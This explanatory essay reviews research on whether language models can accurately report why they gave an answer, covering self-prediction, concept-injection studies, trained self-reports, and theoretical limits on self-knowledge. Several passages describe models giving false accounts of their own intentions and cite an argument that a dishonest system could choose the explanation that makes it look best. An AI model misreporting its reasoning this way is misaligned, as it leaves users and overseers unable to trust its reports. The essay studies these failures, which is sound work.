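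*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models predict their own behavior better than other models predict it, even without training for the task. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.021). But the other models had been given no information about the model they were predicting, so this comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues'.

They also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, which side it would take in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it. Its predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. They take this as proof that the model has access to its later behaviour. In a smaller model, however, they found that asking for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text, which they suggest produces a more careful analysis of the dilemma. A more careful answer could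 be closer to the model's later choice even without introspection.

### An advantage that close relatives share

A model may report on itself more accurately than a rival can because the rival is built differently. Atkinson and colleagues describe earlier work on judgements about language in which similarity between models explained most of this apparent advantage. If a similar model can report on the first equally well, the advantage comes from similarity rather than from being the same model.

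*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) provides a good test of this. The researchers took features, which are patterns in a model's activations that respond to particular kinds of input, from Llama 3.1 8B. If a feature is active on the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". They fed each feature to an explainer model as though it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce the right description. The explainers included a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, two closely related models, and two that differed more.

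The table shows two scores out of 100. One measures how well the descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions. The other measures how well descriptions of complete activations, which the explainers hadn't trained on, predicted what those activations respond to.

| Explainer | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
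| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (trained further to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (a larger model) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B (an unrelated model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No explainer, only the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama's predecessor explained Llama's features as well as Llama did. The larger Llama and Qwen did worse, partly because their activations have a different format from Llama's and the researchers had to train a translation between the formats. When they prepared the translation for the larger Llama in advance, its score on new features rose from 63.9 to the 74.1 in the table. Much of the apparent self-knowledge here seems to be the ability to read activations in a familiar format.

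That ability is still useful. A model trained to explain itself needed only 0.8% of the training data to do as well as copying the description of the most similar feature. Li and colleagues also report that models have an advantage in predicting how removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change their own answers.

### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models notice a state that nobody has pointed out. He recorded a model's activations as it read a request such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The résult was a pattern representing dust. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

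At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the word, so it couldn't have worked out the concept by reading its own response. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions didn't make it answer "yes" more often, which rules out a general tendency to agree.

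Most trials failed. In some of them, the injected concept plainly affected the model's response but the model didn't report it, much like an unmentioned cue. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model said it didn't detect any thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model for its reasons. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when he had injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. So its account of its intentions depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word suited the conversation. When it accepted the word as intentional, its account was false, because Lindsey had written the word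 himself.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection but could not name the concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of cases. Llama 3.1 405B showed the same gap at lower rates.

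When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models could partly read an injected concept, we would expect near misses instead, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but have no reliable access to what it is. The injection itself probably explains why they sometimes name the concept correctly, because pushing a model towards "ocean" makes it more likely to say "ocean" when it has to say something. The models named the concept correctly much less often when the researchers stopped the injection before the response began. In another test, the researchers made the model say the concept word earlier in the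 conversation. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4 points, which suggests that detection and naming work differently.

Even detection was less specific than it first seemed. At many layers, the models answered "yes" just as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection. In 29% of trials at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands. At the better layers, it still claimed to detect an injection more often than it made these false claims, so some real detection remains after the controls.

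Singh and colleagues question what the models detect, because in these experiments "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. The researchers therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two, so they seem to have reacted to anything unusual.

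This kind of detection would help little in explaining everyday answers. A user offering a guess is ordinary, so a model that detects only unusual states wouldn't detect the guess's influence. Even if it did detect that something had affected its answer, it might confidently name the wrong cause, much as people do when they explain their judgements with plausible causes.

### Reports that anyone could make from the text

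In other experiments, researchers ask models to predict labels calculated from the models' own activations. In one, a model reads sentences about good and bad actions, and the researchers give each sentence one of two labels according to a pattern in the model's activations. They show the model some of the labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Because the labels depend on the model's activations, the researchers took success as evidence that it can monitor them.

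Singh and colleagues gave simple classifiers only the sentences as they enter the network, before any layer has processed them, and the classifiers did at least as well as the models. They also changed the pattern so that the labels no longer tracked whether an action was good or bad. The new labels still came from the model's activations, so a model that could read those activations should have been able to learn them. But the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common label.

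They found the same problem in a test closely related to the question of users' guesses. For example, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. The model has to predict how strongly it favors its learned answer in such conflicts. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. The models may therefore have been estimating which facts are hard to override, without observing any conflict in themselves.

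An experiment can exclude such shortcuts by keeping the text the same. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The score was calculated from the models' activations, but the models weren't told how. They could raise it only by changing their activations, and four open-weight models showed no reliable ability to do so. The experiment tests whether models can control their internal states, which may be harder than reporting them.

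### Trained reports that miss their subject

Training can make the problem harder to spot, because a trained report may be accurate almost every time. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was on a given word. The reports closely matched the real values on new text. The researchers then changed the neuron's value while the model was running and asked the model to report it again.

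The reports often followed the change for neurons in early layers at words near the end of the text, but didn't follow it at all for neurons in late layers at earlier words. The model had learned to predict the neuron's activity from something that usually accompanies it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Someone could likewise report an oven's temperature from its dial setting, and would be right until the thermostat broke.

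They largely fixed it by changing the value during training too, and rewarding the model for reporting the changed value. The training minimises

loss = *w* × (error on natural values) + (1 − *w*) × (error on changed values) + β × KL

where *w* balances the two kinds of error and the KL term keeps the model's ordinary predictions close to the original's. The reports then followed the changes much better and stayed accurate on natural values. They also held up better on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers that the training hadn't covered, and a neuron's activity is much simpler than a reason for an answer.

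*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, argues that for any mechanism that reads an internal state, another could produce the same reports from the prompt alone. Researchers can tell the two apart only by changing the state and checking whether the report changes.

### Looking for shared machinery

Atkinson and colleagues looked for the difference inside the model. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded. To find such reports, they repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with random preferences, training Qwen3-32B on the fictional characters' choices alone and testing it at different points in training.

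| | Correlation of choices with assigned preferences | Correlation of reports with the preferences behind its choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By step 1,000, the model had learned to choose, but its reports of what it based its choices on were still poor. Over the next 2,000 steps, those reports became accurate, while its choices improved only modestly.

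To see what had changed, the researchers removed the trained additions to the model one layer after another. In the later version, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough for the layers that produce language to use them. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that never learned to report accurately under normal training. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

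A single run hints that the early version could partly identify its preferences. In that run, the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it reported, and its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have worked out its preferences by considering what it would choose, although the researchers didn't test this.

They then asked whether choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of the network. To find out, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the parts together. Switching off a part and seeing how the output changes is the most direct test of whether it matters, but this takes a separate run for every part. The researchers gradually turned the trained additions up from zero to full strength and calculated how much each part contributed to the change in the output.

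This gives every part one score for choosing and another for reporting. The researchers compared the two lists by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* and *b* are the lists, and the result is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a model has three parts, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choosing. If the scores for reporting are 3, 0 and 1, the similarity is 0.9. If they are 0, 1 and 3, it is 0.1, because the part that matters most for reporting does nothing for choosing.

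The researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character. One model in each pair started from the early version and reported inaccurately, and the other started from the later version and reported accurately. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

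Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts that scored highest for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the trained effect. This is good evidence that their reports and choices had a common cause, which grounded reports require.

However, some other effect of longer training could explain the difference, because every accurate reporter started from the later version and every inaccurate one from the early version. Among characters from the early version alone, where training time was equal, similarity rose only weakly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.197, with a 95% confidence interval that barely excludes zero).

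The method also can't show that an individual model introspects, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account for unrelated reasons. And Singh and colleagues wouldn't consider shared machinery sufficient for introspection, since one stored preference could produce both the choice and the report without the model representing that it has the preference.

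### When the source of accuracy matters

A model can therefore report its reasons accurately from stored knowledge, by simulating its own answers, or because the same internal cause produces both the answer and the report. In this sense, Turpin's suggestion that it might do so without introspection is right. If developers have measured how often users' guesses sway the current version of a model, the model can report the result to a user, and she would learn nothing more from a grounded report of the same tendency.

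The difference matters when the model's behaviour changes. Stored knowledge describes the model as it was, so it goes out of date unless further training updates it. Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o partly kept up with its new behaviour, as did the models whose explanations stayed coupled to their answers. But Qwen3-32B at step 1,000 had already adopted new preferences and mostly couldn't report them. Developers who tested only its choices would have had no reason to doubt its explanations.

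Stored knowledge also doesn't help with an influence that has never come up before. Self-simulation can reveal such an influence if someone names it, but a model can't imagine the question without a feature it hasn't thought of. The strongest reason to want introspection is that a grounded report could in principle reveal an influence nobody suspected. So far, there is little evidence that models can do this. When Lindsey injected a concept into Opus 4.1 and asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that he might inject one, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

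Stored knowledge usually lets a model say only what probably caused a particular answer. A model could do better if it could accurately simulate how it would have answered without the user's guess, but the models that Christian and Mazor tested were bad at this. A grounded report might describe what happened this time, but Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports for each character and compared the averages with the model's general preferences, so their result doesn't show that any single report explained a particular choice. For now, a user who needs to know whether her guess decided a particular answer will learn more by removing it and asking again, several times if the answers vary, than by asking the model to introspect.

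## How much could any system report about its own workings?

Today's models may be poor at reporting on themselves only because of how developers build and train them. Some writers go further and argue that no system could fully know or predict itself. Several of their arguments rest on theorems. If those theorems covered a model's account of why it answered New York, no amount of training would help.

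### A model that contains itself

According to one regress argument, no finite system can contain a complete model of itself. The model would be part of the system, so it would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end, and a finite system doesn't have room for infinitely many models.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) give what they label a proof sketch that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They define an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a model that predicts it. They argue that a process can't be aware of itself, because the awareness would be part of the process and would need a further awareness to cover it. They treat two processes that monitor each other as one larger process, which can't be aware of itself either. The proof therefore depends on the claim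 that a process can't be aware of itself.

For descriptions, the first step is wrong. Consider this instruction:

> Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quoted part. The quotation doesn't have to contain a smaller copy of itself, because the same words are used twice, once as an order and once as text to copy. Programmers use this trick to write programs that print their own code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, begun in the late 1940s, works the same way. One part builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller runs the two in turn. The blueprint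 describes these three parts but not itself. The machine builds a new set of parts from the blueprint and then attaches a copy of the blueprint to them.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result in 1938. Number all possible programs, and let φₙ stand for what program *n* does. Take any computable procedure *f* that turns one program's number into another's and always finishes. Then there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like its transformed version:

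φ₍ₑ₎ = φ₍f(e)₎

*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses Kleene's theorem to show that a system can contain a complete description of itself. Let *f*(*n*) be the number of a program that ignores its input and prints *n*. By the theorem, some program *e* does the same thing as program *f*(*e*), which prints *e*. Program *e* therefore prints its own number, which identifies the whole program.

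A program can also simulate itself. Zhang and colleagues describe one that runs the first *T* steps of its own code, a construction that Nigel Cutland named "introspection" (in a different sense from the one used here). The simulated program simulates itself in turn, but this regress ends after a few levels because each level completes fewer steps than the one above it. Suppose *T* is 1,000 and each simulated step takes ten real ones. In its 1,000 steps, the simulated program completes about 100 steps of its own simulation. The program inside that completes about 10, and the next about 1.

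The argument is stronger against a stricter demand, that a system monitor everything it does as it does it, including the monitoring. If every level of monitoring uses at least a minimum amount of computing, an endless series of levels would need more than any system has. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume such a minimum, and the argument depends on it. If each level used half as much computing as the one before, the whole series would use only twice as much as the first level. The assumption is reasonable for real computers, so complete live self-monitoring is probably impossible.

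But Brcic and Yampolskiy also say that a model of a process should be simpler than the process, and a simplified model can include itself without becoming much larger. A company's accounts, for example, cover the cost of its accounts department in a single line, with no second set of accounts to describe the first. So they haven't ruled out a system being aware of itself in their own, less demanding sense.

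None of this shows that a language model has a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can read their own parameters. The parameters also wouldn't fit in the text a model can take in at once. A model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, needs 128 billion bits, while a million tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) carry at most about 17 million bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Even a full description would be of limited help. Researchers have every parameter of Qwen3-8B, and they still had to run it with and without cues to find out what sways it.

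Zhang and colleagues say that true introspection requires unbounded recursion, with models of self-modelling nested to any depth. Their own construction stops after *T* steps, because Kleene's theorem requires a procedure that always finishes. Their proofs therefore don't support the extra requirement that recursion be unbounded. Zhang and colleagues also conjecture, by analogy with von Neumann's machine, that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, and they accept that the recursion theorem alone doesn't show that current models fall short.

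### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A system can have its complete code and still be unable to forecast its behaviour correctly. Suppose a model has to write down whether it will answer Rome or New York, and then has to read this forecast and give the other answer. If it forecasts Rome, it answers New York, and if it forecasts New York, it answers Rome. The forecast *P* is correct only if

*P* = not-*P*

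which has no solution. More knowledge or computing power wouldn't help. Yet the model's behaviour may be perfectly regular. An outsider who knows that it always writes "Rome" when it's stuck can predict that it will answer New York, as long as the model never sees the prediction.

Takács traces this kind of argument to the philosopher Karl Popper, who in 1950 derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. In 1960 the British brain researcher Donald MacKay applied similar reasoning to human choices. If a scientist could tell from a woman's brain what she was about to choose, she would have no reason to accept his prediction before choosing, because believing it would change the brain state he based it on. If he tried to allow for that change, he would have to allow for the effect of the allowance too, and so on. MacKay concluded that the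 choice remains open from her point of view, even if the world is deterministic.

That regress sometimes ends. Suppose a model reads a forecast *p* of the probability that it will answer New York, and then answers New York with probability 0.8 − 0.6*p*. A forecast of 0.80 would make the true probability 0.32, and a corrected forecast of 0.32 would make it about 0.61. Each correction is smaller than the last, and the forecast converges to 0.5, where 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. That forecast is still right after the model reads it. An accurate forecast exists whenever the probability changes continuously with the forecast. The *P* = not-*P* construction, which logicians call the diagonal argument, applies to all-or-nothing forecasts of a system that reacts to them sharply.

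*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives a general limit on inference that covers observation and memory as well as prediction and doesn't depend on the laws of physics. Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), defines an inference device as a pair of functions, *X* and *Y*, of the universe's entire history. *X* can represent how someone has set up the device, including the question put to it, and *Y* is its yes-or-no answer.

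Suppose we ask the device whether its conclusion will be no. If it concludes yes, it's wrong because its conclusion wasn't no, and if it concludes no, it's wrong because its conclusion was no. This argument doesn't require building a contrary machine, so every device has at least one question that it can't answer correctly.

The result rules out a guarantee that a device will be right about every question, but a device that fails on one contrived question may still be right about millions of ordinary ones. Laplace thought that complete knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction, and Wolpert writes that the result refutes him only "in a limited sense". Brcic and Yampolskiy, who list many such theorems, add that the limits become much less strict once predictions can be uncertain.

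The paradox produces a contradiction only if the forecast can affect the system it is about. An observer outside the universe, whose forecasts change nothing in it, would not face this contradiction. Takács therefore goes too far in arguing that the paradox rules out an omniscient predictor "even in a Platonic sense" and makes determinism self-contradictory.

Buono's *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) claims that no finite system, including a legal system or a language model, could originate the theorem that states its own limits, although it could understand the theorem if somebody supplied it. His proof requires a system that can express statements about its own derivations, and his appendix lists the objection that language models may not meet this condition. He also assumes that a procedure can always decide whether a statement is derivable by listing every derivation. This fails for statements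 that aren't derivable, because the list is endless and the procedure would never finish checking it. Even if the proof were sound, it would apply only to formal derivation. A model that writes "something I can't detect may have influenced me" isn't deriving a theorem, so Buono's argument doesn't rule out that the model could write this and be right.

Svozil applies the diagonal argument to self-inspection. If measuring a state always changes it, a system can't read its own state correctly. He accepts that in classical physics the disturbance could in principle be arbitrarily small, and that only quantum mechanics sets a minimum. Such disturbance matters little for a language model, because a computer can copy the model's activations without altering them.

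However, asking a model about itself can change its behaviour. A chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Suppose the model writes, "Your guess is pulling me towards New York," then compares latitudes because it has noticed this, and answers Rome. That statement may have been true when the model wrote it, but a reader who used it to predict the answer would be wrong. This kind of failure is harmless, since the guess no longer decides the answer.

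### When the quickest forecast is a second run

Even when a forecast has no effect on the answer, producing it may take as long as producing the answer. Svozil points out that a complete self-description doesn't bring omniscience, because no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). This limit hardly affects chatbots, because developers cap the length of a response. Anyone can therefore find out what a model will say by running it, though a faster way to predict the answer would be useful.

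No shortcut works for every program, and the proof combines the last two arguments. Suppose a method could examine any program and determine, within 500,000 steps, whether the program would answer "yes" in its first million steps. Kleene's theorem lets us write a program that obtains its own code, applies the method to it, and gives the opposite answer. This takes at most 500,000 steps plus overhead. If the total is below a million, the method is wrong about this program.

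The theorem rules out only a method that is always right, so most shortcuts remain possible. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 gives the same total, 500,500, almost at once. Similarly, if a language model nearly always defers to users, predicting that it will agree with the user is fast and accurate. The theorem doesn't establish whether a shortcut exists for a particular model's answers, so that has to be tested.

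A model doesn't need a shortcut to check its stated reasons. Running the question again without the user's guess, or having the model call a copy of itself to do so, can show whether the guess affected the answer. This roughly doubles the computation per answer, which is a practical objection and sometimes a serious one, but it doesn't make self-knowledge impossible.

### What fits into a few sentences

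A report also has limited room. At each position in the text, each layer of a mid-sized model might produce a list of 4,096 activations. At 16 bits each, the list can hold up to

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

while a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. Writing out one list exactly could therefore take nearly 4,000 tokens. A model with 32 layers produces 1,600 such lists while it reads a 50-token question.

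These figures are upper limits, so a complete report may be more feasible than they suggest. For a given model, the text determines the activations, and a 50-token question carries at most about 830 bits. Anyone with the model and the question can regenerate all 1,600 lists without a report. Short descriptions can also preserve a lot of information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rebuilt activations from English descriptions of them.

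Interactions between influences are harder to compress. Suppose 20 features of a question can each be present or absent. They form 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, and the model could in principle respond to each one differently. Describing an arbitrary rule that assigns Rome or New York to every combination takes 1,048,576 bits, or about 63,000 tokens. So for most possible rules, any short list of reasons must leave something out. For example, a user's guess might change the answer only when the user also claims to be a geographer. A list that names the guess and the claim would omit that neither is enough on its own.

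This counting argument is a proof about possible rules, but a model's actual rule may be much simpler. Five weights were enough to determine Macbeth's choice between any two condos, because his preferences about one attribute never depended on another. Researchers would have to measure how often a real model's decisions are as simple as his.

Brcic and Yampolskiy are more pessimistic. They argue that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is a record of the whole computation, or something equivalent. Any simpler account is one of several that fit the decision, and they claim that a reader cannot tell these apart. A dishonest system can then choose the account that makes it look best.

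Their argument, which they again call a sketch, assumes the reader has only the system's past outputs. Either the winters or the user's guess could explain a single answer of New York, but a second run without the guess can distinguish the two explanations. The worry is more serious for influences nobody has tested, because the reader has no second run to compare.

### What a transformer can reach

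The limits so far apply to computers in general, but most language models are transformers, and that design adds more. A transformer processes text in a fixed series of layers, and each full pass produces one token. At each position, a layer receives what the layer below it computed there and at earlier positions. Suppose layer 20 of a 32-layer model computes something important as the model reads the user's guess. Layers 21 to 32 can use the result at later positions, but layers 1 to 20 have no direct access to it at any position. Whatever the last layer computes reaches later positions only through the chosen token.

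This fits two results from the experiments on introspection. Once Atkinson and colleagues' model could report its preferences accurately, it stored them in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues' models failed to report changes made to late-layer neurons at earlier words. Only a few layers could have passed information about those changes to the report, but better training largely fixed the problem, so the architecture wasn't the whole explanation.

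The design also gives a model more access to its past processing than Sarkar's argument against self-explanation allows. When the explanation follows in the same conversation, the model can draw on intermediate results from the earlier text, which the software either stores or recomputes. It loses this access if the system has deleted the original reasoning from the conversation. The model may not use this access, and the experiments on grounded reports test whether it does.

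A model's fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute before it writes anything. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that applies to transformers whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the text. It shows that in a single pass, these transformers can solve only problems in a class called uniform TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that circuits can solve when their number of layers stays fixed and their size doesn't grow too fast as the input gets longer.

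Following five cups through a long series of swaps is probably outside this class, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. Computer scientists widely believe this but haven't proved it. The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't show that a particular model will fail on a particular short question.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single pass can't perform the self-simulation that true introspection requires. This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, at least for simple cases. Binder and colleagues propose that a model works out "Togo" internally and then picks out the second letter, which takes only a little processing after the answer. Working out whether a user's guess mattered is harder, because the model would need to compute its answer both with the guess and without it. To do this in one pass, it would have to run the two computations side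 by side or fit both into the available layers one after the other. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, but ordinary training does little to encourage it.

In one preprint, models gave more contradictory outputs when prompted with paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive but say it doesn't confirm any impossibility theorem. The link to such theorems is an analogy between a logical paradox and a model's confusion, which could have other causes.

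Writing out intermediate steps greatly relaxes the depth limit, because each new token starts another pass that can build on everything the model has written. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can use as many as 32,000 layers in sequence. To follow the cups, it can write down their arrangement after every swap. Zhang and colleagues also credit this point to Merrill and Sabharwal's 2024 work, but they object that the written steps operate on text, not on the workings of the model's parameters, so the result falls short of true introspection. That may be right under their definition, but a user who asks whether her guess mattered doesn't need an account of the parameters.

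The written steps create a different problem, because they become part of what produces the answer. Asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, a model may answer New York immediately but Rome after comparing latitudes. If it writes out its reasoning to explain the immediate answer, it may instead describe how it would have decided by working through the steps. If it tries to consider the question as though it hadn't answered yet, its first answer is still in the text it is reading.

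### Naming the main influences on one answer

A report naming the features that decided a single answer can be very short. There are about 166 million ways to choose three features from 1,000, so identifying the right three takes about 27 bits, which two tokens could carry in principle. In ordinary English, it takes a sentence or two.

Interactions between features are also easier to handle for one answer than for a whole rule. With 20 known features, researchers can remove each one in 20 extra runs and each pair in another 190. They can then find out that the guess mattered only because the user claimed to be a geographer, without testing all 1,048,576 combinations.

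The transformer's layered structure comes closest, of the limits in this section, to affecting this task. An influence that acts in the last few layers could change the answer but leave little information for a later report to use. Even an honest model could then be unable to detect the influence by introspection. Someone who reran the question would still find it and could tell the model.

Finding a model's reasons by rerunning it takes many runs when nobody knows which features to test. A long job application might have 1,000 features that could matter. Testing each one alone would take 1,000 runs, and testing every pair would take another 499,500, with more needed to account for random variation. Testing pairs is sometimes necessary because testing features one at a time can miss two cues that point to the same answer, such as the user's guess and a leaked answer key.
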